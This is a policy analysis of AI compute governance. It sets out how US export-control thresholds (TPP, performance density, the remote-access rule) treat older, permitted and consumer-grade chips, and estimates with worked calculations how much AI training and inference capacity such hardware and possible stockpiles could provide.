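# Older and Consumer-Grade Chips as a Gap in the Governance of AI Computing Power

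## Governing AI through chips, and the chips the rules leave out

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, or the capacity to do it. In practice this mostly means controlling chips. The United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and later extended the requirement to other countries. The European Union and California place duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Researchers have also proposed on-chip mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that would let someone verify or limit where or how the chip runs.

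These measures target the most powerful new data-centre chips. They cover three other kinds of hardware only partly or not at all: older chips that buyers already own, such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020; permitted chips, which manufacturers design to fall just within the export limits; and the consumer chips and workstation cards used in gaming PCs and professional desktops. How much this matters depends on how much AI capability developers can get from weaker hardware. That depends on algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given level of capability requires) and on distributed training, in which groups of machines in different places train one model together over ordinary or long-distance links.

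### Why governments chose chips

Building an AI model takes data, skilled people, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can cross borders as files, and researchers can change employers, but chips are physical goods that customs officers and auditors can count. Very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the leading ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used alongside the processor. A government with leverage over one of these companies can interrupt the supply. Developers of the largest models also need tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and a cluster of that size is hard to assemble in secret.

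This reasoning is strongest for top-end data-centre chips. Shops sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year to buyers whom no exporter screens. A small model needs far fewer chips than a large one. This year's shipment data don't show where a chip from 2021 is running now.

### What makes a chip useful for AI

Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. (FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations in a computing job.) The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but with less precision, so a speed figure means little unless the bit length is given too.

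A chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can hold the whole model. An RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of the same period, has 24 gigabytes, so an owner of gaming cards has to split the model across several of them.

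Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits inference, the running of a finished model. To produce each new piece of text, the chip reads roughly all of the model's parameters. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, which allows about 48 passes per second over a 70-gigabyte model. Although Nvidia slowed down the H20 for the Chinese market, that chip is faster than the H100 on this measure, reading 4,000 gigabytes per second, which allows about 57 passes.

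Interconnect, the links between chips, matters most in pre-training, the stage that builds a model from large amounts of data, because the chips share the work and must constantly exchange partial results. An H100 exchanges data with nearby chips at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own link. The RTX 4090 lacks that link and communicates through the PC's motherboard slot at about 64 gigabytes per second. A group of gaming cards can therefore match a data-centre server in total computing speed but train a large model much more slowly, because the cards spend their time waiting for data from each other.

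### Total processing performance and performance density

US export law reduces most of this to two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines them; the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. For most chips the formula comes down to the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers: either way its TPP is 4,800. Where the results differ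 by bit length, the highest one counts.

Performance density is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

where the area, in square millimetres, takes in all the logic silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

Many chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model follow a set pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed "with sparsity". BIS counts only the speed without it, under a technical note in the rule that regularly causes confusion. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with sparsity. The correct input is half of that, 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Some press accounts give about half this TPP, apparently because they remove the sparsity bonus twice. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

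The same arithmetic for four other Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds without sparsity, gives these values:

| Chip | Type | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | data centre, 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 |
| H100 | data centre, 2022 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 |
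| H20 | data centre, for China | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | consumer | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D | consumer, for China | 294 | 4,704 | 609 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 |

Analysts often measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total nominal speed. By this measure, one H100 equals about three RTX 4090s or nearly seven H20s. Because the conversion leaves out memory and interconnect, it overstates the RTX 4090's usefulness for training and understates the H20's for inference.

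### The US rules from October 2022 to April 2025

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more on speed times bit length, which BIS later renamed TPP. The A100 just met both thresholds, with 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, and justified the control by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons programmes and its use of AI for surveillance.

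Because the law restricted only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could comply by weakening either property. Nvidia weakened the interconnect. For about a year, it legally sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing speed but links reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. An H800 was as fast as an H100 on work done by a single chip, and slower only when many chips had to exchange data heavily.

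In October 2023 BIS closed this route, writing that it had learned that other chips offered nearly the same capability for training AI models as the ones it controlled. The new rule dropped the interconnect condition and judged chips only on TPP and performance density, which meant it covered the A800 and H800. BIS added the density measure because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on speed by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips. If a manufacturer cut the H100 into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, under the ceiling of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4.

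The 2023 limits for data-centre chips have two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a in the regulations, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. BIS believed that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems with the weaker, lower-tier chips. Exporters could send these chips to China after notifying BIS, unless the government objected.

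Under these tiers, a data-centre chip needs neither a licence nor a notice if its TPP is under 1,600, at any density, if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is below 1.6. The last option is expensive because it takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of an H100. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia built it on a die as large as the H100's but made it slower, which keeps both numbers down. Neither number measures memory bandwidth, so Nvidia was able to give the H20 more of it than the H100 has.

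In 2023 BIS also extended the licence requirement to cover several dozen countries, in part because it feared that chips would reach China through third countries. It noted reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. It did not regulate that kind of access until three years later.

The Biden administration introduced two further measures in its last weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights (parameters) of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The second measure, a rule on chip factories, stayed in force. As BIS (2026) summarised it, a factory or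 packaging company that wants to export certain advanced chips must presume that they belong to the upper tier unless it can show otherwise in one of three ways, such as BIS approval of the chip's designer.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 would need a licence for export to China, as would any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Press reports at the time put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of what the H20 offers. The government was again limiting properties that TPP does not measure. Nvidia then prepared another product for China, the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory. Reuters reported in September 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit.

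### The two rules of 2026

Meanwhile, policy had begun to loosen for some data-centre chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is as fast as the H100, so it has the same TPP of 15,832. It has 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

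The 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP helps determine whether an exporter needs a licence, while the newer ceiling of 21,000 determines whether BIS considers the application on its merits. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are from there. BIS still presumes denial for exports from outside the United States and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. It expected about 100 additional applications a year.

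For a long time, a Chinese company could simply rent the chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated the view in 2014. The controls covered the movement of hardware, software and technology, and a customer in Shanghai who ran a job on a server in Malaysia moved none of them.

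The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, changed that. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (Under an executive order, the agency now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The rule requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

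According to Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across the chips, which is about 758 H100s. Running continuously at full nominal speed, that many H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, and a real training run would take longer because it reaches only part of nominal speed. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as one. This definition matters for distributed training because it seems unclear whether it covers a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and joins them only through its own training software. Morrison Foerster says industry should comment on the threshold and on how TPP is added up.

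The control also applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the operator needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export. Data centres that were serving such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that requires reporting. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

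### Where the law divides data-centre chips from the rest

The 2023 limits would have caught many gaming cards if BIS had applied them to all chips equally. The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, and the RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D both exceed the upper tier's density threshold of 5.92. BIS did not want to control the market for gaming hardware, so it treated chips differently according to their purpose.

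A note to the rule exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density. BIS said it wanted to keep the new limits from catching more and more non-data-centre chips as hardware improves. Non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled but qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter needs a written purchase order and notifies BIS before the first shipment to China, and the agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception does not cover military users, military uses or data-centre chips in the upper tier.

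The RTX 4090, with a TPP of 5,280, therefore exceeded the limit by about a tenth. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China, with the same memory and memory bandwidth, about 11 per cent less speed and a TPP of 4,704. If Nvidia sold the same card for servers, its density of 7.7 would put it in the upper tier.

The note's "designed or marketed" test depends on what the manufacturer intends and advertises, not on where the buyer installs the card. Nvidia uses the same silicon in the RTX 4090, the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and the L40 data-centre card, so the label on the product decides much of its legal treatment. BIS seems to have known that the line was rough, since it asked the public how to refine it. In dealings with chip factories, BIS reverses the burden of proof. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS presumes there that an advanced chip is meant for data centres, and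 the November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption.

Chips below all the limits still face some regulation. Since 2022 BIS has listed nearly every modern graphics processor in a lower category that carries anti-terrorism controls, which stop sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea but don't affect ordinary sales to China. Exporters also need a licence for certain items bound for a Chinese "supercomputer". That requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the destination, and the exporter knows little about where gaming cards go when someone buys them through a chain of retailers.

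### Compute thresholds in law

Compute thresholds regulate training runs rather than hardware. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Developers of these models must publish safety information before release and report critical incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

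A compute threshold counts an operation on a gaming card the same as one on an H100, so it leaves no gap for older or consumer chips. But it depends on developers to count their operations and report the total, and a developer outside the reach of EU or California law has no reason to do so. The threshold is also fixed while algorithms become more efficient, so training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations each year and may eventually fall below the threshold.

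### The hardware that escapes

Export controls apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so they have little effect on chips already sold. Chinese companies could buy A100s without a licence before the controls of 2022, A800s and H800s until late 2023, and H20s until April 2025, and no rule requires them to return any of these. BIS defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule on the ground that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. About a year after the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on Chinese-owned companies abroad, some of which had been buying advanced chips in the meantime. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, data centres that already had such chips could go on using and servicing them. The November 2026 rule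 is a partial exception, because it can require a licence when an operator abroad starts renting out chips it has owned for years, but it cannot do so for chips inside China that Chinese firms run for themselves. On-chip mechanisms built into future products would not affect these existing chips either.

Manufacturers design permitted chips to stay within the published limits on TPP and performance density. They cut back whichever property the rules measure at the time, which was interconnect in the A800 and H800, raw speed in the H20, and memory bandwidth in the RTX 6000D. The best chip a restricted buyer can get therefore has different strengths and weaknesses from one year to the next. The remote-access rule also leaves out permitted chips, because it covers only exports of chips that the regulations already list as advanced. When a rule tightens, the permitted chips that buyers have already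 bought join the older stock. The January 2026 rule loosens the controls by letting Chinese companies receive chips several times as fast as the H20 if their suppliers obtain a licence.

The export rules largely exempt consumer chips and workstation cards that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Below a TPP of 4,800, neither the speed limit nor the density limit applies to them, and under the 2023 text a faster card needs only a notice and 25 days without objection. They are restricted mainly by their small memory and slow links. BIS introduced the performance density limit, the only measure aimed at stopping buyers from combining many small chips, but the exemption lifts it for the cards that are easiest to buy in quantity. Workstation cards such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 usually have more memory than gaming cards, which removes one of the two technical handicaps, and they can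 qualify for the same exemption as long as their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. Oversight of large sites also has trouble with this hardware, because an operator can spread it over offices and homes so that no single building holds enough to pass a reporting limit.

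## Calculations: what older and consumer chips can do

The makers' specifications and some arithmetic are enough for a first estimate of what this hardware could do. The results are useful mainly as rough upper limits, and they can be badly wrong if they rely on advertised speed alone.

### Eight Nvidia chips compared

The table gives Nvidia's published figures, with speeds at 16 bits and without sparsity. The column for links counts traffic in both directions. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-centre chips, so the table uses rough market estimates. The H20's price comes from a Chinese order in early 2025 of about 1.3 million chips for $16 billion, described by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Prices for the gaming cards are launch prices, though the RTX 5090 now sells for far more.

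| Chip | Type | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Power (W) | Price (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | data centre, 2020 | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 | 400 | 10,000–15,000 |
| H100 | data centre, 2022 | 989.5 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 | 25,000–30,000 |
| H20 | data centre, for China | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | 400 | about 12,000 |
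| H200 | data centre, 2024 | 989.5 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | 700 | 30,000–40,000 |
| B300 | data centre, 2025 | 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 40,000–50,000 |
| RTX 4090 | gaming, 2022 | 330 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | 450 | 1,599 |
| RTX 5090 | gaming, 2025 | 419 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | 575 | 1,999 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | workstation, 2026 | 300 to 419 | 84 | 1,398 | 128 | 600 | 11,400 in bulk |

The B300 row describes the chip's highest-power version. Nvidia only recently began shipping the B300's successor, Rubin, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

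The speed of the RTX PRO 5500 is uncertain, which matters because it is one of the strongest Nvidia products that Chinese companies can order. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) gives its memory, bandwidth and power, citing Nvidia's product page. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that the card has the same silicon as the RTX 5090 and the same 680 tensor cores, the units that do AI arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* calls the two cards comparable in performance. If the tensor cores run at the same speed as the RTX 5090's, the card does 419 trillion operations per second and has a TPP (the export-control measure of speed) of about 6,700, well over the limit of 4,800.

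Nvidia may instead have throttled the RTX PRO 5500's AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China that has all the RTX 5090's cores but a TPP of about 4,750. If so, the RTX PRO 5500 does just under 300 trillion operations per second. Its memory bandwidth is exactly the same as that of the earlier RTX 6000D, which suggests that Nvidia had the Chinese market in mind. The calculations below use 300 trillion, and also give the result for 419 trillion where it makes a large difference.

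### Why a slow chip can run models well

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip can process the user's whole prompt at once. It therefore does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters, and FLOP/s limits the speed. In the second, called decoding, the chip generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters again for each token, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

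The H20 is slower than the H100 at reading a prompt (prefill) but faster at writing the response (decoding). A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. At 8 bits, an H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second and could read an 8,000-token prompt in 0.6 seconds, while an H20 does 296 trillion and would need 3.8 seconds. But the H20's faster memory lets it write 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. This is the 20 per cent lead in inference that IFP reports.

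The H20's lead shrinks when many users share a chip. Operators process many requests in the same pass, so the requests share one reading of the parameters. With enough requests, arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck again. On these figures, the H20 reaches its ceiling of about 2,100 tokens per second at 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44.

Memory may prevent an operator from running that many requests, because the chip also stores intermediate results for every open conversation. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, an 8,000-token conversation uses about 2.6 gigabytes. With the model loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes free, enough for three such conversations, and the H20 has 26, enough for nine. Operators usually spread a model over several chips, which eases the limit for both. Still, the H20 is better suited to long conversations and the H100 to large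 numbers of short ones.

The H200 makes the value of memory easier to see because it has the same logic die as the H100. According to an IFP report on the H200, the difference is that it has six stacks of more advanced memory instead of five. With the same model, the H200 can generate 69 tokens per second.

The order for 1.3 million H20s was therefore equivalent to about 194,000 H100s by nominal speed but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. IFP called the order more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, which is right by number of chips. By nominal speed, the order was only about as big as Colossus, which held 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 according to Epoch AI. Nominal speed is the better guide to how useful the chips are for pre-training a large model, and memory bandwidth is the better guide for serving users.

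Developers also use inference to build models. They run existing models to generate synthetic training data, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. IFP therefore argues that a chip specialised for inference now helps with frontier development too, and that the export rules, written when inference mattered less, had not been updated to reflect this.

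Memory bandwidth on a single chip is also an incomplete measure of inference performance. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A likely reason is that operators now run the largest models across many closely linked chips, which gives the newest systems an advantage that does not show up in single-chip comparisons. An H20 or an RTX PRO 5500 competes best on models that fit on one or a few cards.

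### Why slow links hurt training

Training takes much more memory than inference. Besides the parameters, the chips must store a correction for each parameter and the running averages used to apply those corrections. This commonly totals about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. That fills 14 H100s, 35 RTX 5090s or 47 RTX 4090s before they have processed any text. The operator must divide the model among the cards, which adds traffic over the links between them.

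Suppose eight chips share every layer of a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 numbers. In the standard method, the chips add up their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so each chip sends about 9.2 megabytes for every token of training text. An H100 sends data at 450 gigabytes per second, half of the two-way figure in the table, so this traffic takes about 20 microseconds per token. The arithmetic takes another 53 microseconds at nominal speed.

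An RTX 4090 needs 159 microseconds for its arithmetic and 287 for transferring data, since it can send only 32 gigabytes per second through the motherboard slot. It therefore spends nearly two-thirds of its time waiting for data. On this estimate, eight RTX 4090s are six times slower than eight H100s, compared with three times slower going by nominal speed.

The estimate is crude. Good software does some of the arithmetic while data is in transit, which helps the cards with slow links most. Chips also never reach their nominal speed, so the arithmetic takes longer than estimated and waiting for data is a smaller share of the total time. If every chip ran at half its nominal speed, the gap would be 4.8-fold.

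### Replacing 10,000 H100s with workstation cards

The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100, so it avoids the gaming cards' worst handicap, their small memory. If its TPP is just under 4,800, matching one H100 in nominal speed takes about 3.3 cards (15,832 ÷ 4,800), which together draw about 1,980 watts, 2.8 times the H100's 700. The next table applies this to 10,000 H100s, which draw 7 megawatts and cost perhaps $250 million to $300 million, and then compares the chips on a different basis.

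| What the cards have to match | RTX PRO 5500 cards | Power of the cards (MW) | Cost at $11,400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal speed, if the TPP is just under 4,800 | 33,000 | 19.8 | $376 million |
| Nominal speed, if the card is as fast as an RTX 5090 | 23,600 | 14.2 | $269 million |
| Memory bandwidth, for decoding | 24,000 | 14.4 | $274 million |
| Training a large model, with waiting time as estimated above | 43,000 | 25.8 | $490 million |

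A buyer needs about a quarter fewer cards than nominal speed suggests for decoding, and about a third more for training a large model. The training figure assumes that the card has the same type of motherboard slot as the RTX 5090, which can send 64 gigabytes per second. The training figure falls to about 39,000 cards if every chip reaches only half its nominal speed. In every row, the buyer needs at least twice as much power as the H100s draw. Demand on the grid is higher, since servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the chips' power draw, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

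The power penalty depends partly on the card. Nvidia's (2026) data sheet for the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, a faster workstation card, lists 3,511 "AI TOPS" at 300 watts. That number counts 4-bit operations with sparsity, so the TPP is 3,511 ÷ 2 × 4, or 7,022. By these figures, the card does slightly more work per watt than an H100, although it probably can't sustain its peak speed at 300 watts.

The smaller RTX PRO 5000 has a TPP of 4,128 by the same method, so it stays under the export limit without throttling. Nvidia sells it with up to 72 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second and a power limit of 300 watts. A buyer would need 3.8 of these cards to match one H100, but together they would draw only 1.6 times as much power. An operator short of electricity could therefore buy more cards and run each at lower power, getting more computing per watt than the first row of the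 table shows.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s is useful but no longer large. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, 10,000 H100s would do that in about two months. According to Epoch AI, the largest single AI site held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. Matching the 2025 record in nominal speed would take about a million RTX PRO 5500s and 600 megawatts for the cards alone.

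### A forecast of a consumer-card stockpile

All this assumes that someone can get the cards. The most thorough estimate of how many a determined buyer could collect is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a forecast published around 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It simulates purchases up to 2035 by a Chinese "stockpiler" that wants as many high-end gaming cards as it can get. To judge how well the cards would work, IAPS reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing.

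The simulation has three scenarios. In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally and limits its purchases to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chip-making largely succeed and policy on consumer cards stays the same. In the massive-investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because BIS would probably react to imports on that scale, and treats the result as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and has to get some of its cards illicitly.

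According to IAPS, a well-resourced effort could build a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. The cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times more nominal speed per dollar. But IAPS expected data-centre chips to train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035, because data-centre chips were improving more quickly.

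IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4. Within five years, it could also train a model with as much compute as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not keep China at the frontier, and would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. Demand for gaming cards would also depend largely on those chips. IAPS expected them to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, so if China could make enough of them and build good software, few buyers would want gaming cards for long.

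The performance gap has grown, as IAPS forecast, but faster than it expected. A B300 has six times the nominal speed of an RTX 5090, already more than the fivefold training gap forecast for 2035, and the difference in link speed should widen the gap further in training. Part of the forecast is now out of date, because a gaming card is no longer the best product outside the data-centre limits. IAPS had noted that manufacturers usually have an incentive to make consumer cards worse at AI so that companies buy the expensive products, but that this could reverse if such cards became the only way to sell to China. The RTX PRO 5500, which pairs the RTX 5090's silicon with 84 gigabytes of memory, looks like an example of this reversal.

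The price advantage over data-center chips has mostly gone. At launch prices, an RTX 4090 offered five or six times the H100's nominal speed per dollar. An RTX PRO 5500 at $11,400 offers 0.7 to 1.1 times the H100's, depending on the card's true speed and the price of the H100. TechRadar calculates that Chinese bulk buyers are paying 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price for the same chip, and the PRO 5500's extra memory explains only a small part of the difference.

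The scenarios vary the buyer's budget and the strictness of the US government, but for the RTX PRO 5500 the tightest limit so far has been supply. Chinese orders have passed 6 million cards (Stan 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*), and Nvidia has reportedly warned partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share at 1 per cent. Deliveries of 5 to 10 per cent would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards, with the nominal speed of about 90,000 to 180,000 H100s. Deliveries of 1 per cent would be about 60,000 cards, with the nominal speed of about 18,000 H100s.

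These numbers allow a rough check on the forecast that a stockpile would be worth a fifth or less of China's own chips. In early 2025 IFP estimated that Huawei had parts for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips, each reportedly about 60 per cent as good as an H100 at inference. Together they would equal about 600,000 H100s. Going by memory bandwidth, 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s would equal about 125,000 H100s, or a fifth of Huawei's total, and 600,000 of the cards would equal two-fifths. Huawei has made more chips since, so the true share is probably lower. The size of the orders still suggests that Chinese chips have not met domestic demand, which was IAPS's main condition for a rush to buy foreign cards.

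### How much older hardware exists

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that the industry had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to install. It builds its counts from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

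A rough split by age follows from the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Working back from 20 million at those rates, and forward on the assumption that growth held through 2026, gives this picture for the end of 2026:

| Year of sale | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total | Typical chips |
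|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 2 | 4% | A100, A800, H800, first H100s |
| 2024 | 5 | 10% | H100, H20, H200 |
| 2025 | 13 | 25% | B200, B300, Google's TPUs |
| 2026 | 32 | 62% | B300, Google's TPUs, first Rubin chips |

Older chips make up a small and shrinking share of total computing power. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the H100 had already dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. But there are still many older chips. The 2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023 would be enough for 200 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each of which could train a GPT-4-scale model in about two months if its owner could assemble it. Older chips also make up a larger share of the number of chips than of total computing power, since an A100 counts as only a third of an H100.

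The count excludes gaming cards because Epoch AI tracks only dedicated AI chips. Every million RTX 4090s would add about 330,000 H100-equivalents by nominal speed.

About 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI. If the share was the same at the end of 2025, China then had about 2 million H100-equivalents. At a delivery rate of 5 to 10 per cent, the RTX PRO 5500 cards sent to Chinese buyers would add 4 to 9 per cent to that. On these numbers, the chips that Chinese firms already have are a larger part of the gap in the rules than the new cards.

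### How long the chips last

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, but its sales database does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI says this is because the exact lifespan is disputed, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use, and retirements barely change the total while sales are growing so fast.

Meta published the best-known figures on chip failures. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and attributed 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' memory. If all 220 of these faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of these chips a year. The true rate must be lower, since engineers can clear many faults by resetting the chip. Even at 9 per cent, more than half of a batch would still work after six years.

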